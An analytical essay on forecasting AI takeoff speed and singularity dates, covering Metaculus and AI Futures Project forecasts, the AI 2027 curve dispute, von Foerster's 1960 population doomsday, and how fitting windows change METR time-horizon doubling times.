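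Both forecasters thought the new model's takeoffs were too slow. It gave a 26% chance of getting from AC to ASI within a year and 43% within three years, compared with Lifland's 30% and 60%. The model left out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which he expected to matter most when software alone was not enough. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's median for AC was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his median for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) was a year and a half earlier. The gap between his two medians was therefore about three years shorter than the model's. He made both adjustments because he thought the model's AC date was too early and its takeoff too slow, not because he thought a later start would make takeoff faster.

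In April 2026, as its expected dates moved earlier, the AI Futures Project also made Kokotajlo's takeoff settings slightly faster. Its model still let a company benefit from better software without retraining its AI. The August update added a simulation of the training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. But Lifland also raised two of his research taste parameters by a little under 10% each because of early results from an evaluation of research taste, and this change speeds takeoff up.

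Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, published his own forecast for the first time. He adjusted it by giving each simulation a maximum takeoff length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum, in case research has bottlenecks that the model leaves out.

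This history offers little evidence that a longer forecast horizon leads people to predict a faster takeoff. The old model's takeoffs were faster, but the group changed the model because of its method. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speed to arrive in the following year and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more.

*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), a question on the volunteer forecasting website Metaculus, asks directly how long after the first "weak" AGI a superintelligent AI would follow. The table shows the combined forecast at four dates.

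| Date of forecast | Median gap | Middle half of the distribution | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12 to 142 months | 283 |
| Mid-2025 | 29.9 months | 8 to 120 months | 320 |
| October 2025 | 32.6 months | 9 to 135 months | 332 |
| Mid-2026 | 28.1 months | 8 to 117 months | 357 |

In November 2024, when the answer to casens's question was 42.2 months, the median date for weak AGI was October 2027, almost three years away. By mid-2026, the Metaculus date was September 2027, little more than a year away. The forecast horizon had shrunk by more than half, and forecasters expected a faster takeoff than before. If long horizons made people predict faster takeoffs, the predicted takeoff should have become slower as the horizon shrank.

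The median forecast on a related question rose instead. *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett, 2020) asks about the time between weak AGI and a superintelligent "oracle", roughly an AI that answers questions. The median was 19.7 months in late 2024, about the same in early 2025, and 22.4 months in October 2025.

These changes are small compared with the uncertainty. In Metaculus's mid-2025 forecast, the middle half of the distribution ranged from eight months to ten years. New people also joined the first question between dates, so the median could have moved without anyone changing their mind. The answers are also not very consistent with each other. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site's median date for the first full AGI. Medians need not add up exactly, and different people answered each question,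 but the mismatch still makes it hard to conclude much from a shift of a few months.

Comparing different forecasters doesn't answer the question either. In 2023 Davidson's simulations put AGI about 20 years away, and he expected superintelligence less than a year after it. In 2026 the Metaculus forecasters thought weak AGI was about a year away and superintelligence more than two years after that. The more distant forecast has the faster takeoff, but Davidson's AGI can do every cognitive task as well as a professional, a much higher standard than weak AGI, so he measures takeoff from a more advanced starting point.

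## How does a curve that reaches infinity set a date, and how does refitting move it?

If each doubling of a quantity takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. A forecaster can work out when that period ends from two numbers: d, the length of the next doubling, and q, the length of each doubling as a fraction of the one before. The total time is

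d + dq + dq² + dq³ + … = d/(1 − q)

In one version of its model, *AI 2027* extended the trend in METR time horizons with d at 4.5 months and q at 0.9, so the curve reached infinity after 45 months. With the same d, it would have taken 22.5 months if q were 0.8, 90 months if q were 0.95, and nearly 19 years if q were 0.98. If q is 1, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity.

The date is this sensitive because it depends on the gap between q and 1, which halves when q rises from 0.9 to 0.95. That gap is hard to estimate from early data. The first three doublings take 12.2 months if q is 0.9 and 12.8 months if q is 0.95, but the curve with q at 0.9 reaches infinity 45 months earlier.

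A smooth version of this curve comes from the economics of research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, apply it to AI that does all of its own research:

dA/dt = cA^(1 + ε)

Here A is software quality, c is a constant and ε is the strength of the feedback. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If ε is positive, better software speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

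The growth rate at any moment is g = cA^ε. As A grows, g rises in such a way that 1/g falls at a constant rate, by ε in each unit of time. It reaches zero, which means an infinite growth rate, after

time remaining = 1/(εg)

For illustration, Li and colleagues set ε to 0.39, a central estimate from other researchers, and start with software doubling every 4.5 months. That makes g about 0.154 a month, so the curve reaches infinity in 16.65 months.

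Each doubling on this curve takes 2^(−ε), or about 0.76, times as long as the last. With that ratio and a doubling time of 4.5 months, the first formula gives 19 months, over two months more than the second. The results differ because the first formula takes "doubling time" to mean how long the next doubling will take, while the second takes it to mean how long a doubling would take if growth stayed at today's rate. Under the second meaning, the next doubling takes 3.94 months rather than 4.5, because growth speeds up in the meantime.

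Neither formula includes AI's current capability or the capability it has to reach, and this omission led to the main dispute about the *AI 2027* model.

### The dispute over the *AI 2027* curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a critique of the model after going through its code. The model started from an 80% METR time horizon of 15 minutes and extended it until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set that threshold at ten years, and a colleague set it at a month and a half. The physicist pointed out that these choices hardly affected the predicted date on the superexponential curve. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years, the superhuman coder would still arrive before the end of 2029.

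The table shows the time from each of two starting points to each threshold, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours. It leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as AI speeding up research.

| Starting METR time horizon | Threshold | Doublings needed | Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | Superexponential, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
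| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings, which take more than 13 years on the exponential trend but only 8 to 15 months on the superexponential one. When another critic ran the whole model from 15 nanoseconds, the median moved from about 2027 to 2035, while the most likely date hardly moved. The median moved that far only because the model gave about 45% of the weight to the superexponential curve and the rest to exponential and slower trends.

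One of the model's developers soon conceded that it behaved unreasonably from such a low starting point. In a fuller reply, the developers argued that the critics had lowered the starting time horizon without also lengthening the initial doubling time. They held that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so an AI with a 15-nanosecond time horizon would be on a much earlier and slower part of the same curve. Extending the curve back 36 doublings from 15 minutes gives a doubling time of about 16 years, and the curve then takes 163 years to reach infinity instead of 45 months.

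This addresses the nanosecond example, but the measured level still has little effect on the real forecast. If METR had found a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, with the same doubling time, the curve would still have reached infinity after 45 months. A new measurement can move that date only by changing the forecaster's estimate of d or q.

The evidence for q was thin. The model gave d an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months but fixed q at 0.9. The forecasters had judged that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. Each step takes between five and six doublings, and six doublings with q at 0.9 reduce the doubling time to 53% of its starting value, so 0.9 fits that judgement.

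The developers later gave a reason to expect long tasks to get easier in this way. Very short tasks depend on specialized knowledge that differs from task to task. Long ones depend more on planning, breaking a problem into parts and noticing mistakes, and an AI that learns these skills can use them almost everywhere. The physicist doubted that the forecasters' judgement held for language models, because these models learn from examples and there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of year-long ones.

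The developers admitted that their thinking about the curve had been underdeveloped, but concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. Lifland also tried estimating how hard each doubling would be without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. They implied that the curve sped up too early, while METR time horizons were still short. He kept the same shape because he could not find a better one that was as simple, and moved q to a median of 0.92 for the December 2025 model. (In that model q applies to the effective compute each doubling needs, so the formula no longer gives a date directly.)

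The curve's shape still mattered a great deal in the new model. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo reported the effect of changing only the trend in METR time horizons.

| Trend in METR time horizons | Date of Automated Coder (AC) |
|---|---|
| Superexponential | 2029 |
| Exponential | 2034 |
| Exponential, doubling about every four months | 2030 |

The four-month figure was roughly the rate since AI companies began relying heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Switching to an exponential curve added five years, and using the faster recent rate removed four of them. Kokotajlo was unsure whether he should have kept the other settings fixed. Someone who thinks the trend is exponential may also interpret a long METR time horizon differently, and so disagree about how long it must be for an AC.

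The older model was less sensitive. With its parameters set to their medians, it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 with superexponential growth and in September 2028 with exponential growth. Even its "exponential" version sped up over time, because the model assumed that AI would increasingly help with research before it could do all the coding.

Forecasters can get similar dates without a curve that reaches infinity. METR's eight-parameter model tracks f, the fraction of AI research that AI can automate. As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the tasks AI can't automate, which multiplies the labour on each of those tasks by 1/(1 − f). Because f approaches 100% but never reaches it, the multiplier stays finite.

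The feedback in this model is too weak to produce a singularity. Once automation is nearly complete and with computing power held fixed, its equations reduce to the smooth curve above with

ε = αv − β

where α is the return to extra research labour, v is how quickly automation rises with AI capability, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. METR's ranges imply that αv is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so ε is always negative. The model still has a median of 2032 for 99% automation, and setting β as high as 0.9 delays that only to 2034. Computing power and software are already improving so quickly that the model reaches 99% in the early 2030s without accelerating to infinity.

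### How refitting moves the date

Suppose a forecaster settles on a value for ε and measures the growth rate again each year. Each time, the predicted date is

predicted date = today + 1/(εg)

If growth is exponential, the growth rate g stays the same and so does the time remaining, so the predicted date moves one year later every year. If growth exactly follows the assumed hyperbolic curve, the time remaining falls by one year every year and the date doesn't change. If growth speeds up by more than the forecaster assumed, the date moves earlier.

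The rule also gives the speed of the drift. If the true strength of the feedback is ε₀, the predicted date moves by

1 − ε₀/ε

years per year. A forecaster who assumes twice the true feedback will push the date back by six months every year, even with perfect data.

The table shows the same thing with doublings. The forecaster always assumes that q is 0.8. The first doubling will take six months, so at first they expect the curve to reach infinity after 30 months. After each doubling they find out exactly how long the next one will take and recalculate. All the dates are in months from the start.

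| True q | First forecast | After 1 doubling | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | True date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 | 54 | never |
| 0.9 | 30 | 33 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.3 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 27 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 22.4 | 20 |

In the second row the singularity is real, but the forecaster keeps moving its predicted date later. A receding date therefore shows that growth is speeding up by less than the forecaster assumed, not that the event will never happen. Four doublings of exact data would also let the forecaster correct that assumption.

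Correcting q can make the predicted date jump. In the first row, the forecaster has watched four doublings of six months each and predicts month 54. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the time remaining from 30 months to 60 and moves the date to month 84. Each further step towards the true value of 1 moves the date by more. Someone who re-estimates q from noisy data after every new model could see their date swing by years in both directions.

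A forecaster who extends an exponential to a threshold has the opposite problem. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away and the next doubling will take six months, so the forecaster predicts month 60. That is correct if growth is exponential, but if q is 0.8, the milestone arrives in month 27, and the predictions after each of the first four doublings are months 49, 42, 36 and 32. Both forecasters use correct data, but their predicted dates drift in a regular way, which is the kind of pattern that tests for predictable revisions are designed to detect.

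### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois dated a singularity in world population. They collected 24 estimates of the number of people alive, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them to

population = 179 billion / (years remaining)^0.99

The best-fitting curve reached an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years. That date is the 115th anniversary of von Foerster's birth.

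Their explanation resembled the arguments about AI research. Animals in a crowded environment compete for food, so their population growth slows. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might invent better ways to support itself and grow faster still. In the notation above, ε was about 1, so each doubling takes about half as long as the last.

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* listed the conditions for the calculation: no nuclear war or similar disaster, a cooperative world society and unlimited food. Nobody expected the population to become infinite. Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted governments to hold it steady, which they thought would mean roughly halving the birth rate.

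Their formula can be turned into a timetable and compared with the years in which the population actually reached each billion.

| World population | Year given by the 1960 formula | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1964 | 1960 |
| 4 billion | 1980 | 1974 |
| 5 billion | 1989 | 1987 |
| 6 billion | 1996 | 1999 |
| 7 billion | 2000 | 2011 |
| 8 billion | 2003 | 2022 |

For decades the prediction seemed to be doing well. Science published two follow-ups, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, both listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. But Willms found that the model no longer fitted data up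 to 2010. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the model to around 2000.

The refitting rule would have given a much earlier warning. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. Keeping von Foerster's ε and using that year's growth rate would have put the singularity 47 years away, in 2015. By 2019 growth had fallen to about 1.1% a year, which puts the singularity 90 years away, in 2109. The predicted date moved 94 years later in 51 years. A constant growth rate would have moved it 51 years, and the fall in the growth rate added the other 43.

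Population growth began to slow in 1968, but the population stayed above the formula's prediction for another quarter of a century. It was already above the prediction when growth slowed, and a change in the growth rate takes a long time to show up in the total. A forecaster who only checks whether AI capabilities are "on track" could miss a similar slowdown. They also need to check whether doubling times are still shrinking as fast as the curve requires.

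Later researchers refitted the curve and got later dates. In 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette estimated a singularity around 2052, using economic data as well as population. David Roodman's 2020 model of world economic output, which includes random shocks, gave a median date of 2047. These forecasts are based on different quantities, so the gaps between their dates do not measure the drift in any one forecast. But even for population alone, *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a singularity around 2100 fits reasonably well if the exponent in the formula is 1.17 rather than 0.99.

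That second fit shows that the original error of 5.5 years did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The error reflected scatter in the population estimates and assumed that the curve had the right shape and would keep it. The formula gave a population of 179 billion for November 2025, but on 13 November 2026 there were a little over 8 billion people.

### When progress arrives in steps

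AI companies release models one at a time, so real progress is less smooth than these curves. Li and colleagues replace the smooth growth with separate advances that arrive at random. In their simplest case every advance doubles the quality of the software. If the average wait for the next advance is m, then after it arrives the average wait for the one after is qm, and the expected time remaining at any moment is

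m/(1 − q)

Their model assumes that the chance of an advance arriving tomorrow doesn't depend on how long researchers have already waited for it. The expected time remaining therefore stays the same until an advance arrives, so the predicted date moves one day later each day. When the advance arrives, the expected time remaining drops by m and the predicted date moves earlier.

With an average wait of 4.5 months and a q of 0.76, the expected time remaining is 19 months. If the next advance comes after two months, the predicted date first drifts two months later and then jumps 4.5 months earlier, ending up 2.5 months earlier. If the advance takes seven months, the date ends up 2.5 months later. These changes cancel out on average, so they are compatible with a perfect forecast. Forecasters who lengthen their timelines during a quiet spell and shorten them after a big release may be updating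 correctly under this model.

The forecast never becomes more precise relative to the time left. In the same example, the mean time remaining is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is always 2.1 to 7.1 times it, so the top of the range is always more than three times the bottom. The range is 9.7 to 31.9 months when the doubling time is 4.5 months, and 2.1 to 7.1 months when the doubling time has fallen to one month.

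Von Foerster's group found something similar when they worked out how well earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday from the data of their own times. They thought Charlemagne could have dated it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The errors shrank mainly because the date was closer, and each was between an eighth and a quarter of the time remaining. They came from estimating the curve, whereas the uncertainty in Li and colleagues' model remains even if the forecaster knows every parameter.

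Suppose a government needs 12 months to put a safeguard in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity. In the model, it has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. At 4.5 months it is too late to have that 95% chance, although the mean predicted date is still 19 months away. Li and colleagues therefore suggest tying such plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date.

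The width of the range depends on how much each advance improves the software. The table varies only this amount and keeps the starting growth rate the same.

| Improvement from each advance | Mean time to singularity | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
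| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

If progress consists of many small improvements, luck averages out and the smooth curve is a good guide. If it depends on a few breakthroughs, the mean date is later but an early singularity is also more likely. Nobody can tell from the data which case applies, because it is unclear what counts as one advance. A major model release may combine hundreds of small improvements, some of which may have needed the others to work.

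### Uncertain feedback, delays and limits

All those ranges assume that the forecaster knows ε, which in practice they do not. Even an ideal observer in Li and colleagues' model may need most of the run-up to distinguish accelerating progress from steady growth. Li and colleagues quote one estimate of the ratio of research returns to the difficulty of finding ideas, with a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09. A singularity requires a ratio above 1. With the same starting growth rate as before, a ratio of 2.09 gives a smooth singularity in about six months, and a ratio of 0.73 gives none.

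The time remaining is 1/(εg), which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If the forecaster thinks values of ε just above zero are possible, very long waits are likely enough to make the mean wait infinite, even among cases in which the singularity is certain to happen.

The median is still stable. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the quoted range and found a 74% chance that the feedback was strong enough for a singularity. Among those cases, the median wait was 17.3 months, but 15% took more than five years and 7.4% took more than ten. For long waits, the chance of exceeding t months is about 8.7/t. Raising the cutoff for waits from ten years to 100 therefore adds about 20 months to the mean, and raising it to 1,000 years adds another 20. A forecaster who averages simulated dates will get an answer that depends on when the simulation stops, which is a good reason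 to publish medians.

A short delay changes the curve more drastically. In the basic equation, each improvement helps with research immediately, but real companies have to train, test and deploy a new model first. Li and colleagues show that if this takes any fixed amount of time, even a day, the curve never reaches infinity.

Suppose deployment takes three months. Existing AI systems then do the research for the next three months, so they can make only finite progress. They produce systems of higher but still finite quality, which do the research for the following three months. The same is true of every later period, so AI quality is finite at every date.

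Growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and the feedback strength from the earlier example, the logarithm of AI quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system that had improved tenfold would reach a hundredfold improvement after one doubling, ten-thousandfold after two, and a hundred-millionfold after three. A forecaster could still predict a date for a hundred-millionfold improvement, even though the curve no longer has a singularity.

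Shifting AI systems from capabilities research to other work, such as safety, can also remove the singularity, but only if the shifted share keeps growing. Permanently shifting half of them makes the wait for the singularity about 2.6 times as long but doesn't otherwise change the curve. To turn the curve into an ordinary exponential, a company would have to shift 47% of them by the time AI was ten times as good as today, and 85% by the time it was a thousand times as good.

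Physical limits would eventually stop the growth. If the rate of new advances levels off at some maximum, Li and colleagues' model never reaches infinity, however strong the feedback was at the start. The limit may be so far away that the singularity formula still gives a good estimate of when AI passes some lower level. With d at 4.5 months and q at 0.9, for example, the thirtieth doubling finishes only about two months before the predicted singularity. But if the curve levels off after ten doublings, AI stops improving after 29 months, and the singularity predicted for 16 months later never happens.

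## How much does the predicted date depend on which recent data are used?

An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so a forecaster who extends one has to choose a finite threshold and work out when the curve will cross it. If h is today's METR time horizon, T is the threshold and D is the doubling time, then

predicted date = today + D × log₂(T/h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and any error in the doubling time is multiplied by that number. A one-month error moves the predicted date by 11 months when 11 doublings remain, but by only three months when three remain.

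This example uses a threshold of 2,000 hours, about one working year. In March 2025, the longest METR time horizon was about one hour, 11 doublings short of the threshold. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours, 6.2 doublings short. The table compares METR's original doubling time of seven months with the 3.6 months reported by Kinniment and colleagues.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 7 months | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Gap |
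|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 11.0 | mid-2031 | mid-2028 | 37 months |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 6.2 | mid-2030 | autumn 2028 | 21 months |

The gap between the predicted dates shrinks from about three years to under two, even though the two doubling times differ as much as before, because fewer doublings remain. Forecasts of the same event can therefore converge without anyone changing their estimate of how fast AI is improving.

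METR changed its tasks between the two readings, so they are only roughly comparable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that take people far longer. Such a change can badly distort a trend. In February 2026, on an intermediate set of tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A rise from 12 to 27 hours in about nine months would mean a doubling about every eight months, less than half the speed that Kinniment and colleagues found. But the new tasks may be harder than earlier tasks of the same length, and the February reading was very uncertain, with a 95% interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours.

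Errors in the time horizon usually matter less than errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which is about four months if each doubling takes 3.6 months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which shifts the date by up to about two months when 6.2 doublings remain. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

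The choice of tasks can matter much more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimated that, compared with METR's tasks, time horizons were about 20 times longer on software work that needs few new ideas and can be checked easily with few resources, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which take 16 months at the fast rate and two and a half years at the slow one.

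### METR's doubling time from three start dates

The seven-month figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) and covers models released from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) compared the original set of 170 tasks with a new set of 228 and gave doubling times fitted over three periods. The table extends each trend from the new estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 2,000 hours. Brackets show METR's confidence intervals.

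| Models from | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | 2,000 hours, original trend | 2,000 hours, new trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 on | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days | June 2030 | July 2030 |
| 2023 on | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | October 2029 | December 2028 |
| 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days | June 2028 | December 2027 |

(METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is nearer six and a half.)

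On the new tasks, changing the start of the fitting window moves the predicted date by two and a half years. The uncertainty within a single window is also large. For models from 2023 on, the interval for the doubling time gives dates from May 2028 to September 2029. METR gives no interval for the windows that start in 2024.

METR calculates these intervals by resampling tasks and test runs, so they show how much the trend might change with different tasks. They leave out how much it might change if companies had released different models, or released the same ones a few months earlier or later.

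The new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth in both of the shorter windows. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed. METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so their old scores still determined the early part of the longer trend line.

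METR considers the new tasks an improvement but thinks their mix of difficulty is slightly different, so they measure a slightly different trend. The new set has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with these tasks.

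Some of the speed-up since 2024 may come from measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI than 2-minute ones, so time horizons could rise quickly through this range without AI improving unusually quickly. On the new tasks, the time horizon rose from about five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, doubling every two to three months. Over the next nine months, once models were past this range, it rose from one hour to more than five, doubling every 3.7 months. Comparing pairs of models is crude, but 3.7 months is still much shorter than seven, so Fithian's result probably explains only part of the speed-up.

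The research group Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks and doesn't use how long tasks take humans. Todd (2026) cites this finding in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which was inspired by METR's work but uses different tasks, gives a less clear result. It estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8) for models released between June 2023 and February 2026. Progress seems to have slowed within that period, since its figures show time horizons doubling every 3.8 months between GPT-4 and o1-preview (September 2024) and every 6.5 months between o1-preview and Opus 4.6. But if the later period starts with o4-mini (April 2025) instead, its doubling time is 4.6 months and most of the slowdown disappears.

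### Long windows and short windows

A long fitting window gives a stable estimate but responds slowly to change. Suppose the doubling time has been seven months for years and then suddenly falls to 3.6 months. A forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon over the past five years, using evenly spaced data. The fit still gives a doubling time of 6.4 months one year after the change, and 5.3 months after two years. This is because the slope of a fitted line depends mostly on growth in the middle of the window. Growth in the most recent year, a fifth of the window, gets only about a tenth of the weight.

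A one-year window would fully reflect the change after a year, but its estimate would be much noisier. Suppose one leading model comes out every two months and each measurement is typically off by half a doubling, which makes it about 40% too high or 30% too low. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, 95% of one-year fits will estimate it at between 2.7 and 5.4 months. With 6.2 doublings to go, the dates predicted by those fits will span 17 months because of measurement error alone. A two-year window narrows the range of estimated doubling times to between 3.2 and 4.1 months and the span of dates to six months.

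Estimates of the doubling time for 2025 show how quickly a figure based on a short window can change. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 historically. Early in 2026, Redwood Research included models from the rest of 2025 and put it at roughly 3.5 months, or 107 days. If a forecast requires eight and a half more doublings, the difference between the two 2025 estimates makes the predicted date about eight months earlier.

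### Was the faster trend going to last?

In early 2025, forecasters had seen about a year of faster growth and did not know whether it would continue. Todd often put forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

One reason to expect a return to the old trend was that much of the speed-up seemed to come from reinforcement learning, which companies had only recently begun to use heavily. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training budget can spend 50 times as much on it without increasing the budget. After that, moving the rest of the budget to reinforcement learning would only double the spending on it, so further growth has to come mainly from a bigger budget.

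There was also a statistical reason to doubt the fast trend. Forecasters chose 2024 as its start after seeing that growth was fast from that year. People who search a noisy series for a change in growth rate tend to find one and to overestimate how sharp it is.

The case for a lasting speed-up is that AI now helps with AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined this inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Outsiders can't easily check this evidence because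 Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed from extra research labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold AI research back. A shortage could still slow research later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case progress would slow if companies could no longer scale up training.

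Progress in 2026 was more consistent with the fast trend continuing than with a return to the slower one. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra went higher in case the recent speed-up was real. According to Todd, most forecasters on one panel expected the 80% METR time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. By then the AI Futures Project's forecasters had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

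Starting from a time horizon of one hour in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about seven hours in November 2026, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 47. The reported time horizon was 27 hours, which is about 70% of the way from the slow forecast to the fast one when measured in doublings, and METR had made the tasks harder in the meantime. So growth had not returned to the old seven-month trend by late 2026. A limit on computing power could still slow growth in 2027 or 2028, before the time horizon reaches 2,000 hours.

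The fast trend also applies mainly to work that a computer can check. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Redwood Research thinks AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. If a milestone such as the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) depends on judgement, a date taken from the software trend could be too early, even if the trend holds.

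### How soon could anyone detect acceleration?

Growth is superexponential only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, so a single change from one steady doubling time to a shorter one doesn't qualify. METR's doubling times show little sign of continued shrinking since 2024, at roughly 3.5 months in 2025 and 3.6 months in the November 2026 update. The doubled rate of progress at Anthropic suggests that the doubling time is still shrinking, but that figure comes from one company and has a wide uncertainty interval.

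Li and colleagues calculated how much data an observer would need to distinguish steady growth from accelerating growth under very favourable conditions. In their model, advances arrive at random, and the average wait between them stays the same if growth is steady but keeps shrinking if it is accelerating. The observer knows the starting rate and exactly how strong any acceleration would be, and sees the date of every advance. After a set number of advances, the observer must decide which kind of growth it is, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

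The table shows the results when growth really is accelerating. The feedback strength is the same as before, and the starting growth rate is equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months.

| Improvement from each advance | Advances needed | Average time needed | Total improvement by then | Average time left until the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6-fold | 10.1 months |
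| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17-fold | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 512-fold | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000-fold | 0.3 months |

If each advance doubles the quality of AI, the observer needs nine advances to decide, which take about 17 months on average. By then AI is 512 times as good as at the start, and less than two months remain on average. If each advance improves quality by only 1%, the observer can decide in less than seven months, with about ten months left.

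The observer has to wait because the gaps between advances are irregular. In this model, the gaps typically vary by as much as their average length, so two or three quick advances could easily be luck. The evidence gets stronger with each advance. For doublings, the ninth gap averages 4.5 months under steady growth and only about half a month under acceleration.

For small advances, the number needed is approximately

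n = 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the amount by which each advance raises the natural logarithm of the rate at which advances arrive. If the acceleration per advance is half as strong, the observer needs about 59% more advances. The exponent comes from the way evidence builds up. The k-th wait differs from the steady case by about kℓ on a logarithmic scale and contributes evidence in proportion to the square of that. The total after n advances therefore grows as ℓ²n³, and it has to reach a fixed level before the observer can decide.

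Real forecasters have a harder task because they don't know the starting rate or the strength of the acceleration. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that not knowing the starting rate raises the number of advances needed by a factor of about 1.6. For doublings, that would mean about 14 advances, which would leave roughly two weeks. If even the slightest acceleration counts, no fixed number of observations is enough to rule it out.

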